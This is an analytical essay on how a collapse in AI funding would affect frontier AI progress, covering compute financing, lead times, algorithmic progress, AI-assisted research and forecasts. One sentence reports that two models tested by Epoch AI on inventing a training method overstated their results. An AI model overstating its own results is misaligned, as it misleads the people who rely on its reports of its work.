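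Jeffrey Heninger's survey of several hundred graphs, published by AI Impacts, is the broadest search for such recoveries. He was testing the argument that if chips kept improving during a ban on AI development, developers could train far larger models as soon as the ban ended, and progress would leap back to its old trend. This stored-up potential is called a hardware overhang. Heninger searched a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies for outside interruptions followed by unusually fast growth.

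His one example was the land speed record, which barely rose between 1939 and the arrival of jet-engined cars in 1963. Jet engines were the improved input, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. The record then jumped, though not quite to the old trend, and another long pause followed.

Heninger also considered the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, but could not find comparable costs from before and after it. He used nuclear power to show how little catch-up people expect in other cases. Its advocates hope that looser rules would cut construction costs tenfold, whereas extending the cost trend of the 1960s to the present would imply a fall of about a millionfold.

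He offers three explanations for the shortage of examples. Temporary bans tend to become permanent or leave strict rules behind. An interruption destroys the excitement that attracts investors and students, and people who have moved to other careers return more slowly than capital does. Finally, the input may improve more slowly when its makers lose a major customer. Record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, whereas AI developers buy a large share of the most advanced chips.

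Heninger's search is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because most technologies never have a sudden interruption from outside, and he did not count how many in his sample had. One recovery out of three interruptions would be a very different result from one out of fifty.

A funding cut also differs from a ban because investors can come back without a vote by a legislature, so the first of Heninger's explanations mostly doesn't apply. Sales of chipmaking machines, for example, recovered within a year of their 2009 slump. Researchers can also keep working on smaller models and cheaper experiments during a cut, and their improved methods would be ready when the money returned. The loss of people and excitement still applies, probably more strongly, because a crash in funding is often itself a loss of confidence.

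AI's own history, which Heninger's sample did not include, provides some support for catch-up. Neural networks had few funders for years, while video game buyers paid for better graphics chips. Once researchers had those chips, neural networks caught up with older methods of speech and image recognition within a few years. That looks a lot like an overhang, although better algorithms and labelled photographs from the web also contributed.

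The faster spending was growing before a cut, the less a better input can make up for it. Suppose a developer's compute had been tripling every year, and then its budget for new chips fell to nothing for three years. If chips gave 30% more computing per dollar each year, the old budget would buy 2.2 times as much when it returned. On the old trend, the developer would have been buying 27 times as much. Even with the better chips, matching that would take about twelve times the budget it had before the cut.

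## Who pays for frontier AI in 2026 and what a shock would cut first

AI developers need more computing every year, and at the end of 2026 cloud companies, lenders, shareholders and customers all help to pay for it. The four biggest spenders, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta, plan capital expenditure of as much as $740 billion in total this year, according to the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is more than twice the cost of the Apollo programme, adjusted for inflation, although some of the companies' spending has nothing to do with AI.

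By May, this spending took up most of the cloud companies' operating profits and was growing by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It has since pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Both companies now spend more cash on running costs and capital expenditure than they bring in, so they must borrow or use savings to keep building at this pace.

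The Bank of England estimates that the large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice last year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). It puts the cloud companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion and expects AI businesses to need still more money in 2027.

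The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned on 26 November that this financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If Amazon invests $1 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's servers, Amazon gains $1 billion of revenue without any outside customer paying. A loss of confidence in AI would reduce the value of Amazon's stake and its cloud sales at the same time.

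### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so it spent about $2 for every $1 it earned. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion in late November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

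Anthropic is closer to covering its costs with revenue. Compute and infrastructure cost it 160% of its revenue in 2025 but only 55% in the first half of 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, 47% more than in the second, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it still made an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed computing bought on short contracts, which costs much more than computing under its multi-year deals, and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

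OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are not quite comparable. When customers buy models through a cloud platform, OpenAI records only its share of the price and Anthropic records all of it, as You and Bye (2026) explain in *An update on AI's most important number*. They put the two companies' combined annualized revenue at about $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

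### How Anthropic borrowed $50 billion

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualized revenue at the time was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that funds the plan. About $34.5 billion is for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and about $15.2 billion is for the data centres to house them.

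Anthropic did not take out the chip loan itself. The deal works like this:

1. A company created for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows from a group of investors led by funds that Apollo manages. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive.
2. AI XPV Platform buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the loan.
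4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chip systems, can take over the lease or arrange to sell the chips.
5. The proceeds of a sale go first to the lenders with a guarantee. Broadcom then pays whatever those lenders are still owed, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

The lenders fall into three groups, called tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom guarantee |
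|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Suppose Anthropic defaulted while it still owed $20 billion to the A lenders and $3 billion to the B lenders, and the chips sold for $8 billion. The A lenders would receive that $8 billion and another $12 billion from Broadcom. The B lenders would lose their $3 billion.

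The guarantee attracts lenders because Broadcom has a longer record than Anthropic and earns money from many more customers. Broadcom gains because it sells more chips, and it puts up no cash unless something goes wrong. At the B lenders' rate, interest on the A2 lenders' $24 billion would have cost $660 million more a year. The B lenders' rate is higher partly because they are repaid last, so the guarantee is worth less than $660 million a year.

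The guarantee also shifts losses from Anthropic's lenders to its supplier, Broadcom, probably when Broadcom's chip sales are falling. Anthropic would be most likely to default if demand for AI had collapsed, and used chips would then sell for little because other owners would be selling theirs too.

The data centre loans work in a similar way. Developers at five sites borrowed before construction against the rent that Fluidstack will pay once each building is ready. Fluidstack supplies the space to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to absorb part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, one of the sites, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a lump sum towards the debt. Lenders there still charge 7.75% interest. Epoch AI suggests they worry about construction delays and the conditions attached to Google's support.

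### Whether lenders will keep lending

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Its best evidence is that investors arranged much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue soared. The B lenders also accepted the risk of an Anthropic default without a guarantee.

Later events support the conclusion. In November Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in value that week, but Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

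But all this lending took place while revenue was growing extremely fast, so it is weak evidence of what lenders would do after a disappointment. The method may also be hard to scale. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip loan as the first in a series that could finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would require up to about $700 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed it all on the same terms, it would be liable for roughly $580 billion, before allowing for repayments. Lenders would probably not trust a guarantee that large, and would want other guarantors or higher interest rates.

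Anthropic's own filings show that its obligations are much firmer than its revenue. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June it had about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract. It has committed to pay $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, while a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would bring in $68 billion.

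Revenue could disappoint even if AI keeps improving. Competition could force prices down, and Anthropic's discounts and price cuts already cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey warns that markets may have overvalued the returns, profits may arrive late, or the public may lose trust in AI (EconoTimes, *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*, 2026).

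### Cash and contracts

Anthropic could survive a long disappointment. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, not counting the share sale. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised from investors by then.

Anthropic has committed to buying computing that averages about $106 billion a year until the end of 2030. If it bought no more than that, its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, and its other costs stayed at about $22 billion, it would fall about $60 billion short each year. Its reserves would cover the gap for almost four years, or for a little over two if revenue fell by half. NASA had no comparable reserve when Congress cut its budget. This arithmetic is rough, and Anthropic's shareholders would probably demand cuts long before the money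 ran out. OpenAI has larger losses and would presumably have to act sooner.

If customers left, Anthropic's fixed contracts would still require it to pay for much of the computing that had served them. It could use that computing for research at little extra cost, so a fall in demand might increase research compute for a while, as long as the company remained solvent.

If investors left but customers stayed, developers could move computing from research to paying customers and earn revenue from it immediately. Kahn puts the cost of serving Anthropic's customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, and Global Data Center Hub puts the cost of all compute and infrastructure at $8.9 billion, which would leave almost three-quarters for research and other uses. The exact split is uncertain because Kahn's figure for research computing and infrastructure alone, $9.7 billion, is larger than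 that total. Still, research probably takes most of the computing, so a developer could serve many more customers without buying more chips, though work on the next model would slow down.

### Lead times

Computing also keeps arriving for a while after the money stops, because companies order it long before they can use it. Epoch AI estimated typical lead times for different sizes of investment when OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute:

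| What a developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Less than $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

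Some projects go much faster. Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

Anthropic orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. If it placed no new orders from January 2027, its supply would keep growing until sometime in 2028, just as NASA kept flying for years after its budget cut on Moon rockets it had already ordered. The same lag would slow a recovery. If Anthropic resumed ordering in January 2028, the new capacity would arrive in 2029, and the shortage would appear after the panic had ended.

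Lead times protect a project only if its funding is secure. Anthropic's stated strategy is to reserve data centre space early and commit to the more expensive chips later, so the chips would be easier to cut. A shock could leave it with buildings and power connections but too few new chips to use them fully. Some of its power contracts last 20 years, while its leases on Broadcom's equipment last five, so it would still have to pay for the electricity supply.

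### Computing that other companies use

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute, which are these two, xAI, and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta, probably used less than half. The rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other things.

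The best developers could keep growing for a time even if the world stopped adding chips, by outbidding everyone else for the existing ones. This has already happened on a small scale. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, to its rival Anthropic. A crash would probably speed up such transfers, because failing companies would have to give up their computing capacity cheaply.

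This reserve is smaller than it looks. If OpenAI and Anthropic have 20% of the world's AI computing and could raise that to 80%, their compute would quadruple, which is one year of growth at the pace OpenAI kept up through 2025. They could not get all of that increase, because Google and Meta earn money from the chips they use to choose advertisements.

The reserve is also shrinking without any shock. If the two companies' compute keeps growing a third faster than the world's, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI argues that once they have little left to take from other users, they could keep their present pace only if worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres more than doubled each year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a plateau could come even without a panic.

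### Governments and China

Governments might step in, especially if they saw AI as a military contest. But $740 billion in one year is a lot to replace, and the Bank of England warns that rising public debts are reducing governments' capacity to respond to shocks. A government could more realistically keep one or two developers going than replace all the private money.

Chinese developers depend less on American investors and are close to the frontier. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese model available for download was about three months behind the best American ones in early December. But Chinese developers also rely on outside funding, because their own revenue could not pay for the next step. You and Bye report that every dedicated Chinese developer was earning less than $1 billion a year in late 2025 or 2026. If American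 companies stopped advancing, Chinese companies could take the lead quite quickly, but they might then advance more slowly without a stronger rival to learn from.

### What would go first

Speculative start-ups would probably lose their funding first. This step has the most direct evidence, since early-stage venture investment in the United States fell by 38% within two months in 2020. The direct effect on the frontier would be small because few start-ups train the largest models, though some untested ideas would be lost.

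The order after that is inferred, mostly from contract terms. Small cloud companies and data centre developers without a strong guarantor would probably lose funding next. Lenders already charge more when nobody guarantees a loan, and in a panic many would refuse to lend at all.

AI developers would then let their short-term computing contracts lapse, because these cost the most and end the soonest. Anthropic already plans to replace its short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity, as Nolan reported.

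Cloud companies would cut their orders for future data centres and chips at about the same time, as telecom companies and chipmakers did after the dot-com boom. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have large profits from other businesses, so they could choose to keep building. That would be harder for Alphabet and Meta than it would have been a few years ago, because they now need outside money or savings to build.

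Leading developers would probably cut research compute last. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless AI systems learn to improve their successors, so it has a strong reason to protect research. Intel similarly protected its research budget in the 2001 slump.

Research's place at the end of this order is the least certain part. Research uses a great deal of computing and brings in no money until a new model goes on sale, so a company running out of cash has an obvious reason to cut it. OpenAI, which spends twice what it earns, might have to do so while its better-funded rivals were still cancelling buildings.

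## How far AI capability depends on continued spending

If an AI developer stopped adding compute but kept its researchers, its models would still improve, because better methods get more performance from the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance has shrunk about threefold a year. This estimate covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text.

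Suppose training compute quadruples every year, about as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute has grown, and better methods make that compute three times as effective each year. Each year's model then performs as if it had been trained with the previous year's methods on 12 times as much compute. Performance rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so methods account for log 3 divided by log 12, or 44%, of the progress. By this rough estimate, models would improve a bit less than half as fast if compute stopped growing and nothing else changed.

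The weak point is "nothing else changed". Developers might not keep finding better methods at the same rate on a fixed stock of chips.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Nobody can observe the quality of training methods directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out the usual way round this, a formula in which capability C depends on training compute T and the level of methods A:

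C = A × T

Researchers measure C and T and use C/T as their measure of the level of methods. The formula implies that a better method multiplies a small developer's results by the same factor as a large developer's.

Earlier work estimated that better methods made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested the main innovations of those years in small experiments and found that they explained less than a factor of ten. Most of the rest came from the switch from LSTMs to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Developers who kept scaling up therefore gained a factor of tens of thousands, while for small developers methods improved at closer to the pace of hardware.

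*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of this idea:

C = min(A, T) × T

Under the second formula, a method helps only a developer with enough compute to use it. If A and T are both 10, C is 100. Tripling A without adding compute then raises C to 300 under the first formula but leaves it at 100 under the second. A spending plateau therefore stops progress under the second formula, however good the researchers are.

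The evidence doesn't support anything so severe. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted statistical models to published results. The models allowed for methods whose benefit grows with scale, but the estimated effect was negligible. Gundlach's evidence is more direct because it comes from training runs, but most of the dependence on scale came from a single 2017 invention. Many of the other innovations the team tested depended little on scale.

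Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have the compute for them. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size, which nobody has searched for very hard.

Discovering a method takes compute too. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, some gains are hard to spot in small experiments, so a developer short of compute might never notice them. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates the compute that went into developing each of 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible on eight high-end chips, a machine costing a few hundred thousand dollars. But that half may not account for half the gain, and among the innovations that took substantial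 compute, the amount used doubled every year. Together, the two studies suggest to me that a plateau in spending would slow the search for methods without ending it, and that a deep cut would probably deprive a developer of the most valuable finds first.

### Developers with smaller budgets

Chinese developers look like a natural experiment because they spend less than the American leaders. Yet Raschka calculates that their best open-weight model, meaning one anyone can download, trails by only about three months. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months. If money mattered as much as developers claim, one might expect a gap of years.

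Following costs less than leading, partly because the compute needed for a given performance falls over time. If it falls threefold a year, a developer that arrives three months late needs about 24% less compute, and one that arrives a year late needs two-thirds less. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's V3 as an ordinary example of this trend. V3 matched or beat Llama 3 405B, an American model, with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models.

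At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute would need about two years to catch up through better methods alone, so one that catches up within months must have more compute than that or be getting something else from the leader.

A follower can train its model on answers from a stronger one, a method called distillation, which is much cheaper than working out how to produce answers of that quality. Epoch AI argues that distillation mostly widens access to a level of performance that somebody has already reached, and does little to raise the highest level. Followers also learn which expensive ideas work. After OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, other developers knew the approach was worth paying for.

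A poorer developer would have none of these savings without a leader to follow. If the American leaders stopped, a follower would close the remaining gap and then face the leaders' old costs, including those of the ideas that fail. The gap also understates the leaders' advantage because it compares public models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that companies hold stronger models they have not released.

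Benchmark scores can also overstate what a developer on a fixed budget could offer its customers. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected historical prices for running models on benchmarks and found that much of the improvement in scores was possible only with more expensive models.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

A capability measure that sped up more than compute did would be better evidence that progress was becoming less dependent on spending. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), in which OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss, seemed to provide one.

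Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain the calculation. The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token (a word or part of a word), takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and 0.76 to 47%.

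OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. By this fit, it fell more in the nine months after February than in the previous three years. Under scaling laws, steady growth in compute brings smaller and smaller falls in loss, so the acceleration must have come from something besides the usual growth.

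Spending may still explain the improvement. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates, since dates can't show whether gains came from bigger training runs or better methods. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then ran several larger training runs on compute it already had. gw presents this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it. If it is right, much of the 2026 improvement was a delayed result of earlier spending, much as the last Moon landings were.

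The break could also be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord has warned. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. The post still concludes that the acceleration is probably real. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no matching break. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which the loss doesn't capture.

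### Progress after pretraining

The same record contains stronger evidence that capability doesn't depend on pretraining alone. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while the models got far better at mathematics and programming. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also stresses that loss leaves out this stage in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes the company's own loss curve.

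Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tried to measure how much progress comes from outside pretraining. Ivanov fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%) did not depend on better pretraining. The result held whether Ivanov measured loss on code or on web pages, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's chart only reflects a growing focus on code.

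This result doesn't show what share of progress would survive a funding cut, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute and developers were spending more on it during those 18 months. Some of the models may also have learned from the output of stronger ones. The result does suggest that a developer that can't afford a new base model could keep training the one it has, which would be cheaper.

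Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for training after pretraining alone to produce an AI better than any human AI researcher. They were discussing a voluntary limit on pretraining, under which companies keep their money and can put it into other kinds of training. A company that had lost its investors would have less money to redirect.

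They also warn that a limit would create an overhang of unused pretraining methods. A funding shock would create one only if enough researchers kept their jobs and still had enough compute to run experiments.

### AI systems as researchers

A developer that lost its funding could also try to replace paid researchers with AI. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether two models could do the most original part of the job. It gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method. They already knew of that method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

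AI could speed up research a great deal without inventing anything, by writing code and running experiments for people who do. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

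METR attributes perhaps 80% of the late-2025 speed-up to AI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's rate doubled about a year later, and each company sped up once. METR also thinks other factors influenced the late-2025 speed-up, so both causes may have contributed.

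*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This shows only that compute did not start growing faster, so Anthropic may still need more of it. Total spending on compute was still quadrupling every year, and Tadepalli objected that compute for research had grown a lot.

Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of speed through extra labour, without an obvious shortage of compute, rules out the view that experiments are so scarce that more labour hardly helps. But a compute shortage could still appear later, especially if compute stopped growing. METR saw no bottleneck ahead, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

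Automating research would also make a funding cut slow progress more, because AI systems need chips to think, while human researchers can keep thinking as they wait for an experiment to run. By the formula that Tadepalli borrows, a company that halves its compute but keeps its human staff makes about 27% less progress in methods. If AI does all the research, halving the compute also halves the labour, and progress falls by half.

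However, better methods let the same chips do more AI research, so progress can lead to further progress even when the budget is frozen. In the idea-production function, a technology grows c/b times as fast as its research input. If AI does the research, the input grows along with the technology, so growth speeds up when c/b is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. Davidson and others call this ratio r.

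The table uses the earlier example, in which methods triple every year and b and c are both 1, so r is 1. In the last column, research input is compute multiplied by the level of methods.

| Compute over the next five years | Methods after five years, research input separate from methods | Methods after five years, AI does all the research |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at its current level | 6.5 | 243 |
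| Halves at once, then stays there | 3.7 | 16 |
| Falls by 90% at once, then stays there | 1.5 | 1.7 |

In this example, full automation would make a plateau harmless, but a 90% cut would do almost as much damage as before. The last column is optimistic because the calculation leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments.

Estimates of r are uncertain, and methods that help only at scale make them too high. Developers usually measure a year's gain from new methods by comparing the compute used to train a new, larger model with the compute the old methods would have needed to match it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented example. A developer trains a model in 2026 with three times the compute of its 2025 model. The 2025 methods would have needed ten times the 2025 compute to match it,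 so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 size they might be only 2.5 times as efficient, and that is the relevant figure if compute is frozen.

Davidson considers the correction small. In this example it lowers r by about a quarter, which would matter if r were close to 1. An estimate of 1.2 would become 0.9, and progress on a frozen budget would slow instead of accelerating. Companies could settle the question fairly cheaply by training small models with their newest methods and publishing the results.

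## Forecasts of AI progress under a funding shock

Few published AI forecasts cover what happens if money runs short. The most explicit is the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which the date when AI can complete month-long tasks moves from 2029 to 2033 under OpenAI's spending plans. The model is a short chain of equations, so the assumption that produces the delay is easy to find.

### A time horizon that follows compute

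In the model, the time horizon H depends on training compute T and the level of methods A:

H = F(A × T)

F can be any smooth function. Methods improve according to the idea-production function, with compute for experiments, E, as the only research input. If E grows steadily for long enough, A grows c/b times as fast as E. Putting the two together gives

growth of H = s × (growth of T + (c/b) × growth of E)

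Here s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. If developers split their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, T and E grow at the same rate, and the formula becomes

growth of H = s × (1 + c/b) × growth of compute

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew at constant rates, which implies that s was constant too. If s stays constant, any fall in the growth rate of compute causes a proportional fall in the growth rate of the time horizon.

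Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at 0.454, so doubling training compute alone makes the time horizon about 37% longer. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for c/b at OpenAI, which makes s(1 + c/b) equal to 0.89. If compute grows 3.8-fold a year, a continuous growth rate of 1.34, the time horizon grows at a continuous rate of about 1.18 and doubles every seven months, which matches the observed doubling time.

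Two quantities that both grow smoothly will always look proportional, which made Moore's law and Wright's law hard to tell apart. To avoid this problem, the researchers compared models that share the same methods but differ in training compute, using two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If s is constant, plotting the time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, should give parallel straight lines.

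The lines were nearly straight and had similar slopes. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope for all 30 data points explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The lines bent slightly at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same text, which left the largest short of data. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 94.9%.

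This test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families of models. The researchers estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does, and they don't consider the result decisive. The test also doesn't cover the other half of the formula, which assumes a link between experiment compute and better methods. Better methods account for nearly half of the growth in the time horizon.

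### How long the delays are

OpenAI's projected spending doesn't slow until about 2028, so easy milestones arrive before the slowdown and harder ones after it. Compared with a continuation of the trend, the slowdown delays the arrival of AI that can do month-long tasks by four years at 50% reliability and by seven years at the harder standard of 80%.

The delays would be longer if the slight bend in the lines is real. When Whitfill and colleagues let s fall as compute rises, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

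Adding human researchers shortens the delays very little. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year while its compute growth halves, the time horizon's growth slows by about 45% instead of 50%. A funding shock would probably slow hiring too, which would bring the slowdown back towards 50%.

The omission of automated AI researchers is more serious. The main model rules out software-only acceleration, so adding a million of them would not change its forecast. Whitfill and colleagues say the forecast holds only until such acceleration begins.

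Recent measured progress has been faster than the model's starting trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time of AI time horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. To reach a working month, time horizons would have to grow about 73-fold from GPT-5's in August 2025, or a little over six doublings. That would happen in early 2029 at seven months per doubling, which is the model's date without a slowdown, and in late 2027 at 135 days per doubling.

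Progress in 2026 also seems to have been faster than the seven-month trend. That trend, continued from GPT-5, would have reached about five and a half hours by May 2026. METR warned that month about figures above 16 hours, presumably because some models were getting close to that level.

Faster growth in compute could explain this without contradicting the model. But METR doubts that compute explains the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and attributes most of that acceleration to AI doing research work. If METR is right, the forecast already leaves out one of the main causes of progress.

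### What flat funding does to compute

OpenAI's projection is milder than a plateau because it assumes that spending keeps rising. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) calculates how fast compute would grow if spending stopped rising. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. The data centre being built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips in 2026, with about 160 times as much computing power. That is growth of 3.55 times a year.

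Most of that growth came from higher spending. The cost of the largest training system was rising about 2.35-fold a year, while computing power per dollar improved about 1.4-fold. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought companies could not afford unless AI had become far more valuable by then. The four biggest cloud companies now plan to spend up to $740 billion in one year, so the 2028 figure looks more plausible now.

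If spending on the largest system stops rising, its computing power grows only 1.4-fold a year. On a log scale, growth slows to between a quarter and a third of its earlier rate. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase that Nesov expected between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years.

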